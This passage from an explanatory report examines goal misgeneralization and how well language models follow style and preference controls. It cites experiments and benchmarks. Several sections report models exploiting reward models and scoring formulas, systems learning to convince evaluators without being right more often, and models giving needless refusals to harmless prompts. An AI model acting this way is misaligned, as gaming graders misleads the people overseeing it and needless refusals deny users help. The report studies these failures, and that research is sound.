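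*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and moving right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

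Another rule, "go to the wall", fitted the agent's training, because every training level ended at a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, as would be expected if it had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall".

They express the inference as Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) · P(goal)

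On the training levels, the goals "get the coin" and "move right" lead to the same behaviour, so watching the agent there doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose that when the coin is moved, an agent would run past it 80% of the time if its goal were to move right and 5% of the time if its goal were to get the coin. Each run past the coin then multiplies the odds in favour of "move right" by 16. The calculation only compares goals that someone has thought of, so it can eliminate candidates but can't prove that the remaining one is correct.

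Untrained settings vary in how well they distinguish between the objectives a model may have learned, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues about expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model's role was to ask for both values before giving the answer. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three correctly, but with none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although it had been told to answer once all the values were known.

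The results for one and three unknowns fit both the intended rule, "ask for the values you need", and another rule, "ask at least one question, then answer". Only the expressions with no unknowns distinguish the two rules, so testing only one and three unknowns would have shown no errors.

### Four rules that fit the same training

Suppose a developer trains a model to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness, with weightings in steps of 10%. At least four rules could fit what it does:

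- Maximize the weighted reward. The model treats the percentages as multipliers and gives the answer with the highest weighted total of harmlessness and helpfulness.
- Copy the nearest trained setting. The model answers as it learned to answer under the most similar prefix from training.
- Follow the words of the request. The model reads the prefix as an ordinary English instruction.
- Please the particular reward model. The model produces whatever features that grader scores highly, even if they have little to do with the quality in the label.

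The table shows what each rule implies for four tests. The second test uses percentages that add up to 140, and the third replaces "helpful" with "thorough".

| Rule | 34% harmless, 66% helpful | 100% harmless, 40% helpful | "Thorough" for "helpful" | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the weighted reward | Best answer for 34/66 | Same as 71/29 | No change, if the model links the new word to the old reward | Scores hold up |
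| Copy the nearest setting | Same as 30/70 | Same as 80/20 | Same as the most similar trained prefix | No clear prediction |
| Follow the words | Slightly more harmless than 30/70 | Fully harmless and moderately helpful | A thorough answer | Scores hold up if the grader uses the ordinary meaning |
| Please the reward model | High scores from the old grader | High scores from the old grader | Features that the old grader rewards | Scores fall |

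It is hard to tell the rules apart using in-between weightings, because the best answer for 34/66 may be the same as for 30/70, and any difference will usually be small.

The percentages that add up to 140 are more informative. With weights of 1.0 and 0.4, the weighted total is 1.4 times what it would be with weights of 0.71 and 0.29, so both pairs rank answers in the same order. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the larger total makes the penalty relatively weaker, as if its coefficient β were 29% lower. A model that copies the nearest setting would behave as it does at 80/20, the closest trained weighting in straight-line distance. If it compared only the first number, it would behave as it does at 100/0 and might refuse to answer. A model that takes the percentages literally would treat them as two separate levels and try to provide both.

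Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO only at weightings that add up to 100%, so this comparison still has to be made. It would need several requests with other totals, because the rules give the same result for some of them. At 70% harmless and 70% helpful, for example, the weighted reward and the nearest setting both lead to 50/50.

A model can also follow more than one of these rules at once. Three of them concern how the model interprets the request, whereas getting high scores from the reward model concerns what the model has learned to produce. A model could use the percentages exactly as multipliers and still exploit its grader's mistakes. Changing the grader leaves the model's input and answers the same, so that test can't show how the model interprets the numbers.

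Different parts of a trained system can follow different rules. The CoinRun agent had an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts had learned different goals from the same training.

### Lost competence and wrong goals

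A model can fail at an untrained setting because the input is so unfamiliar that the model stops working properly, or because it learned the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another.

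The agent with the upside-down view had lost its competence. The one that followed the bad partner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. Shah and colleagues define this in terms of two conditions:

1. The model can still do what the intended goal requires. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a few training examples, is enough to make it do the task well.
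2. Without that tuning, the model's behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal but does fit some other one.

The definition and the four rules for style knobs describe only the model's behaviour. They don't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Garbled text from a model with a style knob would indicate lost competence. For example, the blend of specialist models kept repeating "Start" at an extreme weighting, and that output gave no evidence about its objective. A fluent but entirely serious reply to a request for 100% humour is harder to classify. A tester could put two or three funny answers in the prompt. If the model then writes good jokes, it already had the ability and the prefix failed to elicit it.

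Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly if the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

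The researchers then used reinforcement learning on prompts labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on prompts labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B. The questions under both labels were identical, and the model could still answer them under label A, so the drop came from refusals. The experiment shows that a prefix can hide an ability the model still has, but not how often ordinary training has this effect, because Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters into the model.

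The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a world model and a reward model. A better world model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. More varied training can help with a wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. The developer of a style knob could add a small share of training requests for which the possible rules give different outputs, such as percentages that don't add up to 100.

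The two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that pursuing the wrong goal may itself make a system fail at its task. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether the behaviour is more probable for an agent with some goal than for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for one that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. People therefore have to judge by inspection whether a language model's answers are competent.

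Goal misgeneralization can occur even if every reward in training was correct, because correct rewards may fit more than one goal. If the reward model overrates some answers, however, the reward itself is wrong, and a model that produces those answers has learned exactly what training taught it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this second problem goal misspecification. In one of its examples, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

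Scores can help separate these cases. A model that exploits its grader scores well with that grader but poorly with a more accurate one, while a model that competently pursues a different goal scores poorly with both.

### Changing MAESTRO's objectives through the prefix

Lee and colleagues used BeaverTails and HH-RLHF to test whether MAESTRO could handle an objective that its training had never rewarded. They took a model trained on harmlessness against helpfulness and asked it to trade off humour against helpfulness, then did the reverse with a model trained on humour and helpfulness. In both cases they changed only the prefix, not the model's parameters.

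Each transferred model was compared with a MAESTRO model trained on the new pair and with the base model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 that had not gone through MAESTRO's reinforcement learning but was prompted with the same prefixes. The transferred model covered most of a front. The base model's answers barely changed with the percentages, and the transferred model's range was four to five times as wide as the base model's.

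Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learned to read a stated preference and act on it, rather than just learning a mapping for its training objectives. The comparison with the base model does show that reinforcement learning on one pair of objectives made the model much more responsive to prefixes about another pair. A model that had only memorized answers for the exact prefixes it was trained on would not be expected to improve in this way.

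However, both pairs include helpfulness. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness has already learned to give less detail when the helpfulness percentage falls. If it ignores the word "humorous" and responds only to the helpfulness percentage, its answers will become less detailed as humour goes from 0% to 100%. The humour classifier gives brief replies higher scores, so the humour score may well rise too.

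The same problem affects the reverse test. Most requests in BeaverTails are harmful, so a less helpful reply is often less harmful. A model could therefore appear to follow the new harmlessness setting when it is only following the old helpfulness setting.

A more conclusive test would keep the helpfulness percentage fixed, for example by asking the same model for "50% humorous, 50% helpful" and "50% harmless, 50% helpful". Any consistent difference between the answers would have to come from the new word or its description. Researchers could also train a model on harmlessness and humour and test it on two new objectives, such as formality and brevity.

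A model might pass these tests because of its earlier training. MAESTRO's prefix describes humour in plain words, such as "playful asides". Llama 2 had learned the meaning of those words before MAESTRO's training began, and harmlessness training could hardly have taught it to be playful. Reinforcement learning may have made the model act more strongly on instructions it could already interpret. That would fit "follow the words of the request" and would benefit users, but a new objective would then work only if the starting model could already interpret its description.

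The base model's weak response suggests that earlier training was not sufficient by itself, though it may still have been necessary. Lee and colleagues similarly attribute the collapse of their MO-ODPO re-implementation mainly to how little their starting model could be steered before training. The factor of four to five also depends on the base model, since one that already followed such prompts well would have less room to improve.

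### MetaAligner and six new objectives

An earlier experiment tried more new objectives, but without weights. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to edit other models' answers. Its prompt contains a question, an answer and a list of objectives, each with a one-sentence description. The list is the knob, and an objective can only be included or left out.

The training examples come from pairs of answers to the same question. Suppose one answer is more harmless and more helpful, while the other is funnier. This pair yields two examples, one that trains the model to turn the funnier answer into the other when the list of objectives contains harmlessness and helpfulness, and one that trains it to make the reverse edit when the list contains only humour. Since either answer can be the input or the target, depending on the list, the model can't minimize its training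 loss by always making the same kind of edit. The program also shuffles the order of the objectives on each list.

The researchers had MetaAligner edit the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers to 2,700 questions from the UltraFeedback dataset. The list of objectives started with the four from that dataset's training examples: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers then added six new ones, one at a time: specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, avoiding repetition and keeping the answer short. GPT-4 compared each result with a reference answer from the dataset.

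The 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner raised the win rate by 25 percentage points on specificity, 17.5 on readability and 14.5 on factuality, compared with answers not yet edited for those objectives. Its average win rate on the six new objectives was 48.5%. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 61.25%, while the 1.1-billion-parameter version improved little on most of them. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models being better at interpreting the descriptions. If so, much of the success came from the starting model, as it may have with MAESTRO.

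Some of the new objectives are similar to ones the model was trained on. Factuality is defined as making correct statements without hallucinations, which overlaps heavily with truthfulness and honesty. Specificity means giving facts and details, which helpful answers often contain. A model could therefore do well on both by treating each as the most similar objective from training.

Keeping answers short is unlike any of the four trained objectives, and the smaller models did badly on it. Only the 13-billion-parameter model did better. This suggests that the smaller models relied partly on similarity to trained objectives, and that the largest could make more use of an objective's wording.

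When the researchers listed just one trained objective, such as instruction following, GPT-4 also scored the edited answers higher on the other three. A rise in readability might therefore reflect a general improvement in the answer. But general improvement doesn't explain why the win rate on a new objective usually jumped when the researchers added that objective to the list. Adding fairness also made the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models' answers less readable and less factual, so the instruction did change the kind of edit the models made.

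On the three HH-RLHF objectives, all of which MetaAligner had trained on, its 7-billion-parameter version had an average win rate of 87.6% when editing the large Llama 2's answers. Llama 2 averaged 74.1% when prompted to revise its own answers. The same comparison on the six new objectives would help show how much MetaAligner's training adds to what a capable model can do with the descriptions alone.

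Using GPT-4 as the judge is a further limitation because GPT-4 also supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback. The test therefore used new objectives but largely the same grader as in training. If GPT-4 favours a certain tone or structure whatever the stated objective, MetaAligner could have learned to produce it during training and benefited from it again in the evaluation.

### Scoring old answers with new reward models

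Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO with new graders. They rescored each method's existing answers from the harmlessness-helpfulness tests on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, using one new reward model for each objective. No method had used these reward models in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front of RiC, which puts target scores in the prompt, fell well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

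Their explanation is that RiC learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models, so its answers depend heavily on those models. This fits the idea that the model has learned to satisfy the reward model. The result is still somewhat surprising, because reinforcement learning directly pushes answers toward higher scores and so should have more opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may explain why reinforcement learning held up better.

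RiC's extremely high default targets may also have contributed to its collapse. A grader tends to overrate the answers it scores highest, so a different grader will usually score them lower. Repeating the test with more modest targets would show whether the problem lies in RiC's training or in its targets.

RiC was also well behind MAESTRO with the original reward models, so it is useful to compare how much each method lost relative to its original front as well as their final results.

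On HH-RLHF, all the methods, including MAESTRO, gave needless refusals, such as the one about yogurt, that only the original grader scored highly. With the new graders, the harmlessness-heavy half of every front therefore got worse on both objectives at once. MAESTRO had learned its reward model's mistakes in this region, and it kept its lead because the other methods had too.

Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful, so refusing them is correct. This makes it better for ranking the methods, but it also means BeaverTails can't reveal needless refusals. A model that weighs the harm in each answer will often respond to a harmful prompt the same way as a model that refuses whenever harmlessness has a high weight. Harmless prompts can distinguish the two, and the models refused those too often.

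A good result with a second reward model is also weaker evidence if the two reward models share errors. The original harmlessness and helpfulness graders both learned from HH-RLHF. The developer of the new harmlessness grader has published another reward model, whose page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists HH-RLHF among its training data. If the new grader also learned from HH-RLHF, it may have some of the same biases. The two harmlessness graders disagree over refusals, so they don't share every error, but they may still share others.

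A fall in scores also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have exploited the old grader, or the new grader may define the quality differently, so that an answer good by one definition is poor by the other. The DPA paper gives the second explanation for its weaker results with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. People could settle such cases by rating a sample of the answers on which the two graders disagree most. If they sided with the new grader, the model probably exploited the old one. If they were divided, it is more likely that the label, such as "helpful", has no single agreed meaning.

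## Plain-language style requests and unusual trait combinations

Most people ask for a style in words or pick it from a menu. A request such as "friendly" or "a bit more formal" usually doesn't correspond to a trained numeric setting, so nobody can list which settings the model was trained on. The closest equivalent to an unseen setting is a combination of familiar qualities that rarely occur together in ordinary writing, such as formal text that a child could read.

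### Style menus in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can choose a personality, which OpenAI describes as a style and tone that leaves the model's abilities and safety rules unchanged. The options are Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025, OpenAI added a second set of controls, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists them as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Each can be set to More, Default or Less.

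Seven personalities and four three-way controls allow 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations, some of which combine conflicting traits. A user can choose Cynical and then increase the warmth, or choose Efficient, which is meant to give answers without extra words, and ask for more enthusiasm. Saved memories and custom instructions add further requests and can override the personality.

Some of the descriptions are worded to keep the controls separate. For example, the Less option for warmth specifies a more neutral tone with the same length and completeness, presumably because a less warm answer would otherwise tend to be shorter.

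Neither of OpenAI's help pages reports a test of combinations. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a journalist who tried the controls for a weekend found that they worked instantly and as described, but this is one user's impression. Experiments that put similar requests in the prompt and measure the results provide better evidence.

### Miscalibration and side effects

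Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and summaries of television episodes. They used formulas to score each text on four dimensions:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a US school grade calculated from the words per sentence and the syllables per word.
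- Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Lexical diversity measures how long a text typically runs before its words become repetitive.
- Length is the number of words.

They rescaled each dimension so that 0 to 1 covered most of the range in their collection of 8,303 texts. Each request named three of the four dimensions, as in "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", and added "slightly" or "much" for small or large changes. The fourth dimension was supposed to stay the same. The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each.

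Chang and colleagues sampled the requests evenly across the possible changes. In real conversations, people often want text that is more formal and longer but rarely more formal and shorter, so a test built from chat logs would mostly contain the common combination.

Let z₀ be the scores of the original text, z* the requested scores and ẑ the scores of the rewrite. The steering error is the straight-line distance between z* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split this error into a part that lies along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

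miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from z₀ to z*

side effects = error at right angles / distance from z₀ to ẑ

If a user asks for formality to rise by 0.4 and reading difficulty to stay the same, but both rise by 0.3, the rewrite falls 0.1 short on formality, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The unwanted change is 0.3 and the total change is 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. A score of 0.71 means that the text changed as much in the unrequested direction as in the requested one.

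Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some miscalibration is unavoidable, because "slightly" and "much" don't specify an exact amount.

Side effects improved much less. The best median in the Llama 3 family was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, so its typical rewrite moved slightly further off course than in the requested direction. That is still better than the median of about 0.91 expected from random changes in four dimensions, where there are three ways to go off course. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models had similar problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

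### Reading difficulty and formality move together

When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make harder texts more formal as well. The formulas for difficulty and formality don't require this, since long sentences full of pronouns and verbs score as difficult but informal.

The link between difficulty and formality made some combinations harder to obtain. When a request changed both in the same direction, Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404. When it changed them in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal", the error was 0.535. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in the largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models they tested.

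They suggest that the models reflect a correlation in ordinary text, where difficult writing is often formal. The experiment does not establish this, because it did not vary how common each combination was in a model's training data. In the source texts, several of the dimensions tended to rise together. When Chang and colleagues removed the influence of the source text and the request from Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, many of the remaining correlations had the opposite sign. This complicates the explanation, because it shows that the model did more than carry over the correlations in the texts it was rewriting.

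### What prompting, resampling and training repaired

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies, starting with better prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. When they added specific editing advice, such as combining short sentences, and removed the instruction to change nothing else, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe with every prompt, even those that told the model it "MUST not change anything else".

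The second remedy, best-of-N sampling, keeps the rewrite with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one. Llama's side-effect score fell to 0.673. The model can therefore write better answers than it usually does, but they are rare. Each doubling of attempts, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a formula to score each attempt, which a user who asks for "warm but formal" doesn't have.

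For the third remedy, they trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning to reduce its steering error. They simplified the task to two dimensions, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of them. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests about texts not used in training.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
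| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error greatly improved calibration but left side effects about the same. The original model copied the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which the trained model stopped doing. These copies ignored the request but had no side effects, so they explain part of the original model's low side-effect score.

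The last two rows show why a reward needs to cover both kinds of error. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects almost eliminated them, but its error on the requested change was larger than the change itself.

Since training used single changes, a request to change both dimensions was a new combination, like the withheld pairs of control codes. Before training, the average side-effect score was 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues interpret the closing of this gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the dimensions more independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because side effects got worse on same-direction requests. The original model's copying may have made its scores look too good, so the comparison is inconclusive.

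The trained model also sometimes exploited the formulas. When asked to make a news article less formal, it changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added many adverbs and interjections, which the formality formula counts as informal. The extra words lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6.

### A worked example: formal, very short and easy to read

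A heating engineer might ask a model to rewrite a message to a customer so that it is formal but very short and easy to read. The table applies Chang and colleagues' formulas to the original and three possible rewrites. The formulas suit longer passages, so the scores only illustrate how the dimensions interact.

| Message | Words | Reading grade | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey, I just put a new valve in your heater. | 10 | 1.3 | 50 |
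| The technician completed the installation of a replacement valve in the residential heating system. | 14 | 13.5 | 93 |
| Valve replacement complete. | 3 | 9.2 | 100 |
| The heater has a new valve. | 6 | 0.5 | 83 |

The 14-word version sounds formal in a familiar way, by removing "I" and "your" and replacing the verb "put" with the noun "installation". This raises the formality score, but the words now average two syllables each, compared with 1.1 in the original, which alone adds more than ten grades to the reading difficulty.

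Cutting the message to three words still leaves the reading grade above 9, because it removes short words such as "a" and "in" and keeps the long ones.

The last version satisfies the whole request by using short nouns and a short sentence, so the combination is possible, but the usual ways of making text formal or brief make it harder to achieve. The short version also leaves out who did the work. If the engineer expects a formal message to include a greeting and a courteous closing, it may be impossible to write one that is also very short.

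A link between dimensions could make opposed requests harder to meet. Suppose a model makes only half of each requested change, and each change it makes in formality or difficulty also moves the other by half as much in the same direction. If the user asks for both to rise by 0.4, each rises by 0.2 directly and another 0.1 through the link, for a total of 0.3, so the link makes up part of the shortfall. If the user asks for formality to rise by 0.4 and difficulty to fall by 0.4, each moves 0.2 the right way and then 0.1 back, for a total of 0.1, and the link increases the shortfall. In both cases the whole error lies along the requested direction, so it would count as miscalibration and the side-effect score would be zero.

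Chang and colleagues give the example of a Reddit post that a user wanted more formal but easier to read. The untrained model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question". It raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which added about seven grades to the reading level. The trained model raised the average word length to 1.4 syllables, but it shortened the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which was enough to offset the effect of the longer words on reading level. Chang and colleagues chose this example because it showed the largest improvement, so it isn't typical.

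### When friendly means less professional

In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of formulas to judge qualities such as warmth. They collected 13 style words that researchers often put in chatbot prompts, including "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "curious". Eight models answered each message twice, once with an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response" and once without it. The judge then decided which answer was more friendly, more professional and so on.

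In everyday conversation, six of the eight models gave less professional answers when asked to be friendly. With Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found the friendly answer more professional than the neutral one 37.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Across all pairs of different style words, the average shift was 16.6 percentage points. The similarity of the words' meanings explained only about 13% of the variation in these results, so a user can't reliably guess the side effects from the words.

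The effects also depended on the word used in the prompt. Asking for a helpful answer made the answer more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing answer made it less helpful.

Cho and colleagues then asked for both qualities at once. For each model, they picked one strong side effect in everyday conversation and one in task-oriented requests, and changed the prompt to counter each, as in "Please be friendly but professional." In 14 of the 16 cases, the second quality landed on the desired side of 50%. It improved by 28.5 points on average, while the original quality lost 13.5 points. In two cases the original quality fell below 50%, so the answers no longer showed it more than neutral ones did.

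Training was no better on balance. When six of the models were trained with DPO to prefer the combined prompt's answers, the second quality improved by 29.8 points, but the original quality dropped by 26.9 points and fell below 50% in seven of 12 cases.

Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Gemma 4 E4B's friendly answers contained words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with good wishes and offers of help. If the same words make an answer friendlier and less professional, any writer has to trade one quality against the other. The experiment has no reference answers showing the best possible balance, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the model and how much from the language itself. Cho and colleagues also held length constant, so their results don't cover requests for brevity.

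### Personas whose traits rarely occur together

Some trait combinations are uncommon but possible. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested models on such combinations, using opinions rather than style. They asked models to write statements from the viewpoint of a person with a given group identity and opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to the group makes the opinion less likely in Pew Research Center survey data.

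The study covered 60 opinions and seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters. The table shows the average share of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

| Topic | Opinion only | Common combination | Incongruous combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
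| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Success rates averaged 9.7 percentage points lower for incongruous combinations than for common ones. Every opinion appeared with both of the opposing groups, so the difference can't be due to some opinions being harder to express. Adding the expected group to an opinion barely changed the success rate, while adding the unexpected group lowered it.

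This is clearer evidence of a failure than the rewriting results, because a correct answer was always available. The prompt stated the opinion, and the model only had to support it. Liu, Diab and Fried suggest that the models overgeneralized from the group, and sometimes gave the group's stereotypical opinion even when told to take the opposite one. People with such mixed views are not unusual. In another Pew survey, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

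The gap varied between models and topics. GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 100% to 83.5% on politics but showed little or no gap on race and gender. Its success rate was high, but its statements were much more alike than those of the other models and covered a narrow range of views.

These models are old, and later work does not settle whether the gap has closed. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) trained small add-on networks to help models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stay close to a person's backstory. Accuracy in predicting that person's survey answers rose from 27–29% to 38–41%, but the improved version also had several earlier turns of conversation, which may account for some of the gain. The paper's main comparison of common and incongruous personas measures word overlap and variety of vocabulary, which do not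 show whether the model expressed the right opinion.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that three models raised or lowered each of six personality traits as instructed, but notes that this doesn't show whether the traits relate to each other as they do in people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that models refuse some requests for personas that seem contradictory.

### Training on many written preferences

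A developer can also train a model on many different written requests, hoping it will learn to follow new ones. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) did this with Janus, a model based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Each training example began with a system message (also called a system prompt). One message described a Python mentor who provides code immediately, assumes basic knowledge, offers several solutions and respects a code of ethics.

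To produce these messages, the researchers started with four broad areas: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They wrote 107 example values within these areas, and GPT-4 Turbo generated many more. For each of about 66,000 questions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three different sets of values, turned each set into a system message and answered the question accordingly. This produced 197,000 training examples.

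The test used 921 new system messages that people had checked for quality. Human judges rated Janus's answers at least as good as GPT-3.5's in 72.4% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of an early version of GPT-4 in 66.4%.

An ablation helps to show what the written preferences contributed. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no system message | 3.88 |
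| Generally helpful answers, standard system message | 3.87 |
| Tailored answers, no system message | 4.01 |
| Tailored answers with their system messages | 4.17 |

Tailored answers raised the score by 0.13 even when the model never saw the preferences behind them, perhaps because they were better answers in general. Adding the system messages raised it by another 0.16. This suggests that the model learned to use the written preferences, as MAESTRO may have learned to use its prefix, but that only about half of the improvement came from them.

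Another reason for caution is that Janus's score dropped only slightly when Lee, Park and colleagues removed the system messages from the test, even though the judge still scored how well each answer suited the missing preferences. A model can therefore score well on this test without following the request closely. But Janus's answers to the same question varied more between system messages than GPT-4 Turbo's did, so the messages had some effect.

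Later work also personalizes the reward model. *P-GenRM* (2026) builds one that combines several scoring schemes for a single user and draws on the preferences of similar users. Using similar users' preferences should help most when a user's tastes are common.

The combinations in the Janus test were new, but not necessarily unusual. GPT-4 Turbo chose each set of values in the training data to suit the question, which probably favours qualities that naturally go together. Researchers could sort the test messages by how often their values occur together in the training data, then compare the scores for common and rare combinations. That would show whether broad training narrows the kind of gap that Liu, Diab and Fried found.
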